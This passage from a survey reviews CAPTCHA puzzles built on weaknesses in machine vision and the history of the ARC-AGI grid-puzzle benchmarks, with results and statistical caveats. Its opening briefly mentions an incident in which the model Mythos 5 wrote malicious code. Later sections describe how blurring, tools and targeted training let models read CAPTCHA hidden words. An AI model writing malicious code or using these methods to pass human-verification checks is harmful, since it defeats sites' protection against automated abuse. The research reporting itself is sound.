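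The two models also came from different companies, and the Mythos 5 run was older. Anthropic first described the incident on 30 July, seven weeks before Schneier wrote. In HLL, models available at the same time scored from 9% to 90% on clean pages, so a difference between models could explain much of the contrast. But Mythos 5 was not weak in general. Сизов notes that it wrote the malicious code easily, and that the sign-up page held it up.

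Each case is one anecdote about one model, so neither gives a success rate. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to run both models with the same harness on both tasks, with and without the time limit.

An agent can also doubt a correct answer that it already has and reject it. In September 2026, researchers reported that an AI solver had overruled a correct answer from a simple script. This kind of error does not fit neatly into the five steps, because the solver had the right answer but misjudged which source to trust. Better vision alone would not necessarily prevent it. A script written for one puzzle can be more reliable on that puzzle than a more capable general model.

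Research from the same month found that solvers can improve with use, so a low score on a new puzzle may not last. Designers who want puzzles to resist solvers for longer have looked for tasks that exploit known weaknesses in how vision models process images.

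## Puzzles built on weaknesses in machine vision, 2025 to 2026

Designers of earlier CAPTCHAs usually chose a task they believed machines could not do, and later attacks showed whether they were right. From 2025, several research groups first ran tests to find tasks on which people beat vision-language models by a wide margin, then built puzzles from them. Many of these tasks exploit how the models take in images. A typical model cuts a picture into small square patches and converts each into a list of numbers, and it receives a video as a selection of separate frames.

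### Words and objects hidden in a scene

*GestaltBench*, a November 2026 benchmark by Pu, Sun and colleagues, includes a picture of a park bench under cherry blossom, with white ornaments on the bench that spell the word "Faith". A person who squints or steps back sees the letters instead of the ornaments. Models usually describe the scene. GPT-4o read the word, but GLM-5V-Turbo, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.AI, reported seven ornate objects resembling chess pieces.

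Image generators can produce such pictures in bulk. The designer supplies a drawing of the hidden word or object and describes a scene, and the generator paints the scene so that its shapes and shading follow the drawing.

*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned these pictures into a multiple-choice test. It generated 50 versions of each picture and kept the one that a similarity measure rated least like the original drawing. The visitor chooses among four descriptions, one of which names the hidden content while the others describe only the visible scene. Some of the wrong descriptions are long, which makes models more likely to choose them.

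GPT-4o and a Gemini model of the same period identified none of 30 hidden images and chose the predicted lure every time, even on a second attempt. Of 23 people, 20 passed at the first attempt. People failed mainly because they could not name a television character they recognised.

These samples are small, so a model that fails 30 times out of 30 could still have a true pass rate of about 11%. The four-option format is a bigger weakness, because a program that guessed at random would pass 25% of the time. The lures made the models do worse than chance, but they help a site only against programs that fall for them.

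One proposed cause of the failure is that the model cuts the picture into patches. A hidden letter spreads over many patches, and each patch shows only a bit of bench or blossom. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the letter survives this step in Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers the model computes from the patches. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting that a picture contained hidden text. They were much worse at naming the character, scoring at most 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters. Using only the patches that made up the character raised the score to 0.77.

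The researchers then held the number of patches at 64 and blurred away the fine detail. The model's reading score, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose from 29 to 67 out of 100. So the patches preserve some trace of the text, and fine detail is a major reason the model cannot read it. The number of patches may also matter, because the experiment could not fully separate the two effects.

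### Shapes that exist only in movement

For *Time Blindness* (2025), Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues made 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black and white dots. In most of them, the dots inside the outline of a word or object drift one way while those outside drift the other. People group dots that move together, so they can see the word or object only while the video plays. Six people identified 98.0% of the contents. All 29 models in the results scored 0%, and models in the Qwen series kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

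Seeing too few frames cannot be the only reason the models fail, because four models scored zero at every frame rate, including 30 frames a second. People do need many frames, as three people identified 95.6% of a sample at 30 frames a second, 59.4% at 10 and none at one. Upadhyay and colleagues think the models look for objects in each frame before they combine the frames, and here no single frame contains an object.

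They supported this by using a standard algorithm to calculate where the motion changed direction and drawing the resulting outlines on the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and the score of the open model Qwen2-VL-7B rose to 51.5%. Both stayed below 4% on clips of moving scenes, where the outlines were fragmented. The models could often name a shape once the algorithm had extracted it from the motion.

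### Turning objects in the mind

Spatial puzzles depend on a third ability, which people use to rotate an imagined object and keep track of the result. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people took to decide whether two shapes matched grew in proportion to the angle between the shapes, as if people were rotating one of them in the mind.

Kharlamova, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial CAPTCHA*, built seven types of puzzle on this ability. In one, the solver works out what a figure standing in the scene would see, and in another, the direction of the sun. A program chooses settings such as the number of objects and the viewing angle, builds a three-dimensional scene, and calculates the answer from its geometry. It then adds wrong answers that are nearly right, discards ambiguous scenes, and draws the rest. Like the distorted-word programs, it can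 produce new puzzles together with their solutions.

The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 31.0% of 1,050 puzzles, while random guessing would solve 21.4%. It solved 60% of the puzzles about alignment and direction (chance was 16.7%) but only 25.3% of those that required imagining several steps, no better than guessing.

Kharlamova and colleagues argue that models lack the internal model of space that people use. On puzzles about unfolding a solid, the models answered quickly and usually wrongly, which suggests that they relied on surface resemblance. But this evidence is indirect, and the researchers also blame a shortage of training data, which could be fixed without changing how models work.

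The human score is less certain than the model scores. The main results give 89.5%, but a comparison table gives 99.8%. Both are presumably generous, because a puzzle counted as solved if at least two people chose the right answer, while each model had only one attempt. If three people saw each puzzle and their mistakes were independent, 89.5% would mean each person answered correctly about 80% of the time.

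The gap is still about 50 percentage points, but a site could not rely on a single puzzle. It would have to require four correct answers in a row to push o4-mini's pass rate below 1%, and a person who is right 80% of the time would then pass on only 41% of visits.

### GestaltBench: where the gap is wide and where it reverses

Knowing which visual tasks separate people from models helps designers choose puzzles. Pu and colleagues collected 2,813 images in twelve families, based on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people see separate parts as a whole. The families fall into four groups: completing a form from damaged parts, seeing a whole emerge from scattered elements, recognising something after a transformation, and finding a hidden image that competes with a visible one.

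Each of eleven models received one question per image. The question included an explanation of how the image was made and what kind of answer to give, such as an animal or an English word. For the hidden pictures, it included an instruction to look as if from a distance or while squinting. Seven people each answered 60 questions drawn from a sample of 120 images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the best result among the eleven models on each family.

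| Group | What the viewer must recognise | People | Best model | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged parts | Chinese phrase with strokes missing | 62.86 | 78.10 | −15.24 |
| Damaged parts | Chinese idiom fused into one character, easier | 62.86 | 1.01 | 61.85 |
| Damaged parts | Chinese idiom fused into one character, harder | 42.86 | 7.69 | 35.17 |
| Scattered elements | Animal drawn with typed symbols | 68.57 | 47.35 | 21.22 |
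| Scattered elements | Animal in black and white patches | 71.43 | 88.24 | −16.81 |
| Scattered elements | Figure in coloured dots | 65.71 | 46.55 | 19.16 |
| Scattered elements | Phrase split between letters and their shadow | 77.14 | 78.50 | −1.36 |
| Transformation | Mirrored text | 37.14 | 78.50 | −41.36 |
| Transformation | Person in an abstract portrait | 57.14 | 7.93 | 49.21 |
| Competing images | Word hidden in a scene | 82.86 | 8.38 | 74.48 |
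| Competing images | Phrase hidden in a scene | 88.57 | 17.54 | 71.03 |
| Competing images | Animal hidden in a scene | 80.00 | 5.03 | 74.97 |

Across the families, people averaged 66.43% and the eleven models averaged 18.68%. The best model, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69%. The models named the animal in 78.39% of 800 ordinary photographs, which shows that they could follow the instructions and recognise animals. Three models also answered the same 60 questions as two of the people. The models scored between 18.33% and 30.00%, and the two people averaged 66.67%.

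The gap between people and models varies greatly by family, and in four of the twelve, at least one model did better than the people. The human figures are based on only 35 answers per family, so the true rate for hidden words could be from about 67% to 92%. That uncertainty is small next to a lead of 74 points, but it matters for the closer families. Several families also test knowledge, since a viewer cannot name a fused idiom or a portrait without knowing the idiom or the person.

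Results on the two families made from animal photographs suggest why models succeed on some images and not on others. One family turned the photographs into stark black and white patches, and eight of the eleven models beat the people. Pu and colleagues suggest that the conversion removes texture and leaves the outline. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that blurring away fine detail makes hidden text easier for a model to read. The other family rebuilt the photographs from typed symbols, which fill the picture with fine detail. GLM-5V-Turbo scored zero on these, and described one cow as a portrait of a person with long hair.

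The researchers then used four families in a prototype CAPTCHA. Each challenge showed nine images and asked the visitor to select every image containing, for instance, a zebra. A blind guess would be right about once in 511 attempts. Seven people and three models attempted 16 new challenges, four per family.

| Family in the challenge | People passed | Models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Word hidden in a scene | 96.43% | 0% |
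| Animal drawn with typed symbols | 78.57% | 0% |
| Animal in black and white patches | 57.14% | 83.33% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 32.14% | 0% |
| All sixteen challenges | 66.07% | 20.83% |

People had their largest lead over machines in the benchmark on hidden animals, but two out of three failed the CAPTCHAs built from them. A visitor has to judge all nine images correctly, so a large lead on single images does not guarantee a usable CAPTCHA. Hidden words worked best and are the strongest candidate of the four.

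Even for hidden words, the models made only 12 attempts, four each, and failing all of them is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 24%. It would take about 300 failures in a row to show with reasonable confidence that programs pass less than 1% of the time. Pu and colleagues call the prototype a proof of concept and say it needs testing against attackers who adapt.

### Endless puzzles and the "cognitive gap"

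In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues made a much larger set of puzzles and tested agents on live web pages instead of models on saved images. The puzzles include counting the holes in shapes, matching a flat pattern to the cube it folds into, reading text visible only through motion, and clicking red dots before they disappear. For 25 of the 27 families, a script generates each puzzle and its answer from the same rules, so it can produce practically unlimited new puzzles without anyone labelling them. People made the puzzles in the other two.

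A puzzle family entered the set only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of 20 trial puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a random ten. This filter partly explains the low scores of similar models.

People with a computing background solved 98.8% of the puzzles in an average of 31 seconds. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.2% and 3.0%, and three others solved about 1%. A second group of eight people without computing backgrounds solved 85.2%. One of them, aged between 80 and 90, solved 66.7%, so the puzzles are harder for some legitimate visitors.

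Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "cognitive gap" between human intuition and the step-by-step planning of agents. They argue that existing CAPTCHAs break down into small steps that an agent can check one at a time, whereas the new puzzles do not. As evidence, they report that longer attempts and more reasoning were hardly related to success on the new puzzles. But scores were close to zero on nearly every puzzle family, and when scores barely vary, no measure of effort can be strongly related to them.

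In the reasoning experiment, Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% of the puzzles on its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% on its highest, which used an average of 18,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. More reasoning alone evidently does not solve these puzzles. It is less clear that the agents fail because they lack human intuition, since some failures came from handling the page. In one jigsaw, the agent looked at the right area but pressed "Submit" without moving a piece.

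The puzzles based on motion raise a similar problem. The agent received a still screenshot at each step, and people in the *Time Blindness* experiment who saw one frame a second also recognised nothing. To detect the motion, the agent would have had to take screenshots in quick succession and compare them. Its failure on these families is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could see motion if it received the video.

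To test how far advice would help, the researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro write a hint for each family from its code, then gave the hints to the agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The overall score rose from 3.2% to 6.4%. Scores on most families barely changed, but the hint closed the gap on the red dots, where the agent went from 15% to 100%. If a site chose among the 27 families at random, that agent would get through on about one visit in 27 from the red dots alone.

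By the standards for earlier CAPTCHAs, even the scores without hints are too high. GPT-5.2's 5.9% exceeds the loosest limit, the 5% set by reCAPTCHA's developers. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks would be prohibitively expensive, because GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 for 135 puzzles, or about $390 per puzzle solved. But Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50, or about 40 cents per puzzle solved. That is still far more than a hired solver charges for an ordinary CAPTCHA, but it could be worthwhile for an attacker who needs only a few accounts.

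### Later models, image tools and training

Giving the same images to older and newer models can show whether these gaps last. Pu and colleagues did this with GestaltBench. On words hidden in a scene, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 4.57%, GPT-5.1 scored 4.31% and GPT-5.5 scored 2.03%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.35% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.38%. People scored 82.86%, 74 to 81 points above these models.

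Scores on other puzzle families changed a great deal between model versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.95% of the phrases with missing strokes, below the human score of 62.86%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 78.10%. On animals made of typed symbols, GPT-5.1 recognised 44.55% and GPT-5.5 only 0.93%. These comparisons are limited because each model gave a single answer of at most 1,024 tokens and could not use tools, which may have left too little room for models that reason at length.

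Stronger models also do badly at reading hidden text. Peng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra on 1,076 pictures containing hidden web addresses, contact details or slogans, which a content-moderation service had collected. On the score that gives partial credit, the three models got 22, 18 and 8 out of 100, and people got 98.6. The test covers the same weakness as GestaltBench but uses different pictures.

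Image tools can help a model find hidden content in a picture, much as squinting helps a person. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid words and shapes in 6,000 generated pictures. An open model found 2.6% of the words and 6.3% of the shapes from the pictures alone, but 63.4% of the words and 33.3% of the shapes when it also received blurred and rescaled copies. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the hidden drawing, which raised the score on shapes to 60.2% and added about 7 milliseconds per picture.

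The same blurred copies revealed 92.3% of the words when they were hidden most strongly, but only 17.6% when the words were hidden most faintly. A designer could respond by hiding words more faintly, though people would presumably miss more of them too. The trained network also did badly on pictures made with a different version of the generator's shape control. In one case it found 4.8% of the shapes, while the blurred copies found 22.6%. Tools did not help every model. Replacing each of Peng and colleagues' pictures with a tiny copy raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 18 to 45 but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 22 to 11.

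Training closed most of the gap on hidden text. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, which had scored 26.5, on about 5,900 examples, 3,489 of them synthetic images. During training, a frozen copy of the model received a shrunken version of each picture and the correct answer, while the model being trained received only the original picture and learned to match the copy's predictions. It then scored 88.6 from the original pictures alone, ten points below people and far above much larger commercial models. It also improved on hidden-text tests by other researchers, from 1.8 to 44.6 on one of them. Its scores on general tests fell slightly, for example from 95.9 to 93.0 at answering questions about documents.

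General-purpose models made almost no progress on hidden words over several versions, probably because developers had not trained them for this kind of image. A small model learned to read most of the hidden words after training on a few thousand pictures. An attacker could train a model the same way to pass a hidden-word CAPTCHA, much as attackers once trained networks on distorted letters.

So far, training has not taught models to recognize patterns carried by motion. Upadhyay and colleagues trained two models on 400 of their videos, and both still scored zero. They also trained two other vision systems just to detect whether a video contained a moving figure, and neither did better than chance. They conclude that current designs cannot extract such patterns. But 400 videos is a small number, and an ordinary motion algorithm already extracts enough for GPT-4o to name most of the still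 objects, so a program that combined the two would not need a new kind of model.

The question is largely open for the other designs. Nobody appears to have published a later model's score on the original IllusionCAPTCHA pictures or on the Spatial CAPTCHA puzzles, where the best result came from a 2025 model. The newest models with published scores on the *Time Blindness* videos include Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025. The Next-Gen puzzles have no published retest either, but Liu, Luo and colleagues retested older ones. By early 2026, leading models passed 80% to 90% of the time on one of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles, which asks the visitor to swap tiles to complete a line.

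## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles, 2019 to 2026

Neural networks learned to read distorted letters by training on examples, and in 2026 a small model learned to read most words hidden in pictures after a few thousand. François Chollet wanted a test on which such practice would not help, so he gave each puzzle its own rule, and nobody can prepare for a particular puzzle.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

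In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers had mostly measured skill rather than intelligence. They picked a task such as chess and counted a program as more intelligent the better it played. But a program's skill at chess may come from knowledge its programmers wrote in, or from millions of practice games. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs contests with Chollet's puzzles, calls this "buying" skill. Unlimited prior knowledge or training data can raise a system's score without making it any better at learning something new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

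His formal measure scores a system over a chosen range of tasks. For a system that learns each task in only one way, it simplifies to

intelligence = average over tasks of w × G / (P + E)

- **w** is the weight of the task, which also reflects the level of skill the system has to reach.
- **G**, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the solution goes beyond the training examples. If the shortest program that handles those examples perfectly also solves the task, G is 0. If that program is no help at all, G is 1.
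- **P**, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contained before it met the task.
- **E**, for experience, is the share it picked up in training, counting only information that was relevant and new to it. A tenth look at the same example adds nothing.

Chollet measures these shares by program length. If the shortest program that solves a task takes 1,000 bits, but only 700 when it can reuse whatever the system contained at the start, then P is 0.3. The full formula also averages over the different ways of teaching the system, weighted by their probability.

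Suppose two systems both start with P = 0.1 and reach the same skill at a task with w = 1 and G = 0.6, so an ordinary benchmark would rate them equal. The first needs E = 0.2 to reach that skill and scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second needs E = 0.5 and scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

Nobody can compute these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI), which Chollet published with the paper, avoids this problem by keeping most of the formula's terms roughly constant. Each puzzle has a new rule, which keeps G high, and only a handful of examples, which keeps E low. The puzzles require only core knowledge, the basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry that children acquire before about the age of four. The share of puzzles solved can then substitute for the formula, unless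 a solver has more relevant knowledge than the designers allowed for, as some models evidently did by 2025.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the definition. The speaker accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. If that is right, a good ARC score would still be evidence of intelligence, but of a narrower kind than the definition suggests.

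### One puzzle from examples to answer

Each puzzle has two or more example pairs (three is typical), each with an input grid and an output grid, and at least one test input for which the solver must produce the output. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, with two attempts at each test input. People see coloured squares. Language models usually receive digits that stand for the colours, with 0 for the background. An invented puzzle in this format could look like this:

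```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
input    output      input    output      input    output
000003   000000      008000   000000      400000   ?
000000   000000      008800   000000      000330
066000   000000      000000   001000      000030
060000   033000      000000   001100      400000
000000   030000      000000   000000      000000
000000   000000      100001   000000      004000
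```

The first input contains a shape made of three 6s and one loose 3 in the corner. In the output, the shape is made of 3s and sits one row lower, and the loose cell is gone. In the second example, an 8 becomes a 1 and the shape drops two rows, so a fixed colour change and a fixed drop of one row can't explain both examples. A rule that fits both is to recolour the shape to match the loose cells, move it down one row for each loose cell, and delete the loose cells.

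The test input has three loose 4s, so the shape becomes 4s and drops three rows. The first four rows of the answer are therefore empty, and the last two are 000440 and 000040. One wrong cell among the 36 would make the whole answer wrong.

This puzzle requires only core knowledge: that the three touching cells form one object, that the object keeps its shape when it moves, and how to count to three. But neither example shows a drop of three rows, so copying the examples is not enough.

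### Program search and the slow years

The developers of the first successful solvers built libraries of small grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring. Each solver tried every chain of operations up to a certain length. If a chain turned every example input into the right output, the solver applied it to the test input. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about a solver in this tradition, reports that such searches dominated from 2020 to 2022.

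This approach becomes slow because the number of possible chains grows very fast with their length. With 100 operations there are 100 million chains of length four. A computer that checks 10,000 a second gets through them in just under three hours, but it would need more than eleven days for chains of length five. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. By the start of 2024 the record was 33%.

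Language models grew much larger over the same years, but their scores barely improved when they were asked for answers directly. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. By comparison, 1,729 crowd-workers solved an average of 76% of the public training puzzles and 64% of the public evaluation puzzles in an independent study described in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but they weren't chosen to be representative. The gap lasted through several generations of language models while the test stayed the same, so it met the definition of a durable gap for about five years.

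Part of the reason was how people used the models. A model that writes out an answer grid directly cannot try a rule on the examples and drop it if it fails. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He reached about 50% on a public set of puzzles. The language model had replaced the hand-built library as the source of candidate programs, but the check against the examples was the same as in 2020. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) places Greenblatt's method at the start of a line of later work.

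### Training on the examples

In June 2024 the new ARC Prize Foundation relaunched the contest, with a grand prize for any open system that solved 85% of the private puzzles. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, and most participants now used neural networks. According to ARC Prize (2024), progress was similar on a separate leaderboard that allowed the largest commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget.

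The main new method was test-time training, in which a model continues to train after it receives the test puzzle, using the puzzle's example pairs without access to the answer. If there are three pairs, the solver hides each in turn and trains the model to predict it from the other two, which gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids produces eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in total, and shuffling the nine non-background colours produces many more. The puzzle's rule changes with the grids, so a shape that fell might now move sideways, but the rule stays consistent within each version.

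MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, did not publish its code and so could not win a prize. First place went to the ARChitects, a team that reached 53.5% with test-time training. Nguyen and Trinh describe how its model learned to write grids as text, trained again on each puzzle, and produced several candidate answers. It then ranked the candidates by how likely they looked in different orientations, because a correct answer should also look right when mirrored.

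Test-time training gave the model something close to what Chollet had asked for, a way to learn a new skill from a few examples. It also relied on the team having first trained the model on large numbers of similar puzzles.

### o3

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough" score by OpenAI's o3, which was not yet on sale. The model solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles in the cheaper of two settings and 87.5% in the other, which used 172 times as much computing. These puzzles are unpublished, but official testing exposes them to commercial models.

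The organisers first estimated the cheaper setting at about $20 a puzzle, which implies about $3,400 for the more expensive one. In 2025 they increased their estimates roughly tenfold. The extra computing raised the score by 11.8 percentage points.

o3 was a reasoning model. Before answering, it wrote a long chain of working in which it could propose a rule, try it on the examples, notice a mismatch and start again. Test-time training also adapts to the puzzle, but by changing the numbers inside the network, whereas o3's adaptation happened in what it wrote. The method was not specific to grids. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about mathematics and programming, among other subjects.

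OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public ARC training puzzles. The rules allow this, since those puzzles are meant for training, but the organisers had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released for sale in April 2025 was a different, cheaper model, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

The very high prices did not last. By August 2026 Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, had matched the 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It cost 45 cents a puzzle on the harder set that followed. Ten entries in the same table, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, scored exactly 98.5%. They may all fail on the same one or two puzzles, and if so, those puzzles may be ambiguous or faulty.

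Other researchers instead tried to use as little knowledge and computing as possible. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own draft answer, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million adjustable weights, compared with billions in a commercial model. CompressARC used 76,000 weights and no prior training. It started afresh on each puzzle and solved 20% by looking for the most compact description that fitted the examples. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

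These systems score well below o3, but they might do better on Chollet's formula than on the leaderboard because it divides by prior knowledge and experience. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of published solvers, found systems with similar accuracy whose costs differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Differences in the systems' prior knowledge are harder to measure, and the price per puzzle excludes training costs.

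### A harder set and its human baseline

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the format and the reliance on core knowledge, but its puzzles were more complex, often with several rules that interact. The designers had reason to add complexity, because the 2020 contest entries had together solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so some form of blind search could solve nearly half the set. The designers also balanced the difficulty of the hidden sets so that a score on one would predict a score on another. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles for testing commercial models and for the contest's running leaderboard, and the private set has 120 for the final ranking.

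Chollet and colleagues report that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. They gave the puzzles to members of the public with no special training and kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each puzzle.

This procedure is good evidence that each puzzle has an answer that untrained people can find. It says much less about how a typical person would score. Suppose ten people try a puzzle that only 40% of the public can solve. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

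1 − 0.6¹⁰ − 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ ≈ 95%,

so such a puzzle would nearly always stay in the set. A test made up entirely of such puzzles would have a "100%" human baseline and an average human score of 40%. The crowd-workers' 64% on ARC-AGI-1 is a reminder that the two can be far apart. A model with 96% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore below the baseline and, very probably, above most people.

### How ARC-AGI-2 fell

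ARC-AGI-2 restored a wide gap between humans and machines when it launched, and the version of o3 released in April 2025 solved less than 3% of its puzzles. The gap closed in about twenty months.

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, best contest entry | private | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | semi-private | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop by Poetiq | semi-private | 54% |
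| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | semi-private | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | semi-private | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | semi-private | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, best contest entry | private | 91.25% |

Contest entries and commercial models face different limits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules forbid internet access and require winners to publish their code. Each entry must work through all 240 hidden puzzles within twelve hours on four modest graphics cards. Commercial models run on their owners' computers for as long as the tester is willing to pay.

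The organisers called 2025 the year of the refinement loop. A refinement loop produces a candidate rule, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to revise it, and repeats until the rule fits every example. Jeremy Berman's system kept its candidate rules in plain English. Eric Pang's kept them as Python programs and saved useful pieces in a library for later puzzles. Pang's system solved 26.0% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*.

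Reasoning models already do something like this as they reason, and they may do more of it than a puzzle needs. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think, a version of the same model that reasons at greater length, used 138,000. But an outside loop still helped. ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that a loop the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro raised the model's score from 31% at $0.81 a puzzle to 54% at $31 a puzzle, which is about $131 for each additional puzzle solved.

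Checking against the examples doesn't catch every wrong program. In the invented puzzle above, a loop would accept a program that drops the shape by the number of loose cells, but never by more than two rows, because that program reproduces both examples, even though it gets the test wrong.

**Program writing under a time limit.** Nguyen and Trinh calculated that Qwen3.8-27B could write about 62,000 tokens for each test input in the contest's twelve hours, enough for one long attempt but not two. They started a long attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt, cut off reasoning that ran too long, and then had the model write a Python program and check it on the examples. Their score on the semi-private puzzles rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, and they attribute most of the gain to this procedure and the rest to training the model on its own correct solutions. The organisers had measured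 42.4% for the same model with no time limit.

With a larger open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they reached 56.67%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built on the same model and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In his system, several agents independently write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. He credits many small choices in design, training and computing rather than any single one. The two teams scored about 30 points apart with the same underlying model, which suggests that he is right to look beyond the model, though they also compressed and trained it differently.

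**Synthetic puzzles.** NVARC, the 2025 winner, trained a small model on 3.26 million puzzles and variants, most of them generated by computer, and then used test-time training. It scored 24.03% at a cost of about 20 cents a puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh tried to take this further with 12,000 new rules and 95,993 puzzles, which they checked for duplicates and for shortcuts that would solve a puzzle without its rule. The new puzzles did not help. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's model from 28.96% to 31.72%, and adding synthetic puzzles to that training did not raise it further.

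Their comparison of the two kinds of puzzle suggests a reason. The output grid has the same shape as the input in 69.8% of pairs in the public evaluation puzzles, but in only 10.2% in the synthetic ones. The synthetic grids are also about twice as large. The model may have practised on puzzles too unlike the test, or it may already have learned all that such practice can teach from NVARC's millions of puzzles.

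Search without neural networks, the method of 2020, also improved. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. That score would have been close to third place in the 2025 contest, though the contest used different puzzles. Combined with NVARC's model, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that search and networks are better together. The evidence is thin, because NVARC's released model had scored 29.72% alone, and its score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of about two points.

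The organisers released the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. Chen, who competed as Fields Model, solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the score won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

NVARC's score corresponds to about 29 of the 120 private puzzles and Chen's to about 109. The contest strictly limits computing power, so Chen's higher score cannot come simply from using more of it. Better open models probably account for a good part of the rise, since the Qwen3.8 models that Frieder, Nguyen and Trinh used did not exist in 2025. The rest presumably came from techniques like theirs.

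### Colour codes that nobody had supplied

While checking Gemini 3 in late 2025, the organisers noticed that its reasoning referred to colours, although their testing software sends the grids as lists of digits with no mention of ARC or colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and described a pattern of 6s as magenta. Nothing about the digits suggests these colours, but they are the ones ARC's own displays use for 3 and 6.

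ARC Prize concluded that the model's training must have included enough ARC data for it to recognise the puzzles from their layout alone. The organisers had kept the test puzzles secret to prevent memorisation, but a reasoning model trained on many public puzzles can still do unusually well on the hidden ones if the two sets are alike. They called this a new kind of overfitting. They could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose or how much it had helped.

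The colour codes show that the model knew the convention, not that it knew the answers. Two other results limit how much contamination can explain. Chen's system ran offline on private puzzles that no commercial model had received, so leaked answers cannot account for its 91.25%. Familiarity with the format is not enough for a high score either, because NVARC trained its model on millions of puzzles in this format and still failed three-quarters of the private set. One way to measure part of contamination's effect would be to renumber the colours, so that 3 no longer meant green, and compare scores before and after.

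Chollet's definition of intelligence counts knowledge of the format as a prior. Because models now have more of this knowledge, the same score is evidence of less intelligence than it would have been in 2019. The human testers had no comparable preparation. The puzzles were meant to require only a small stock of knowledge that every solver shared, but by 2025 nobody knew how much prior knowledge the models had.

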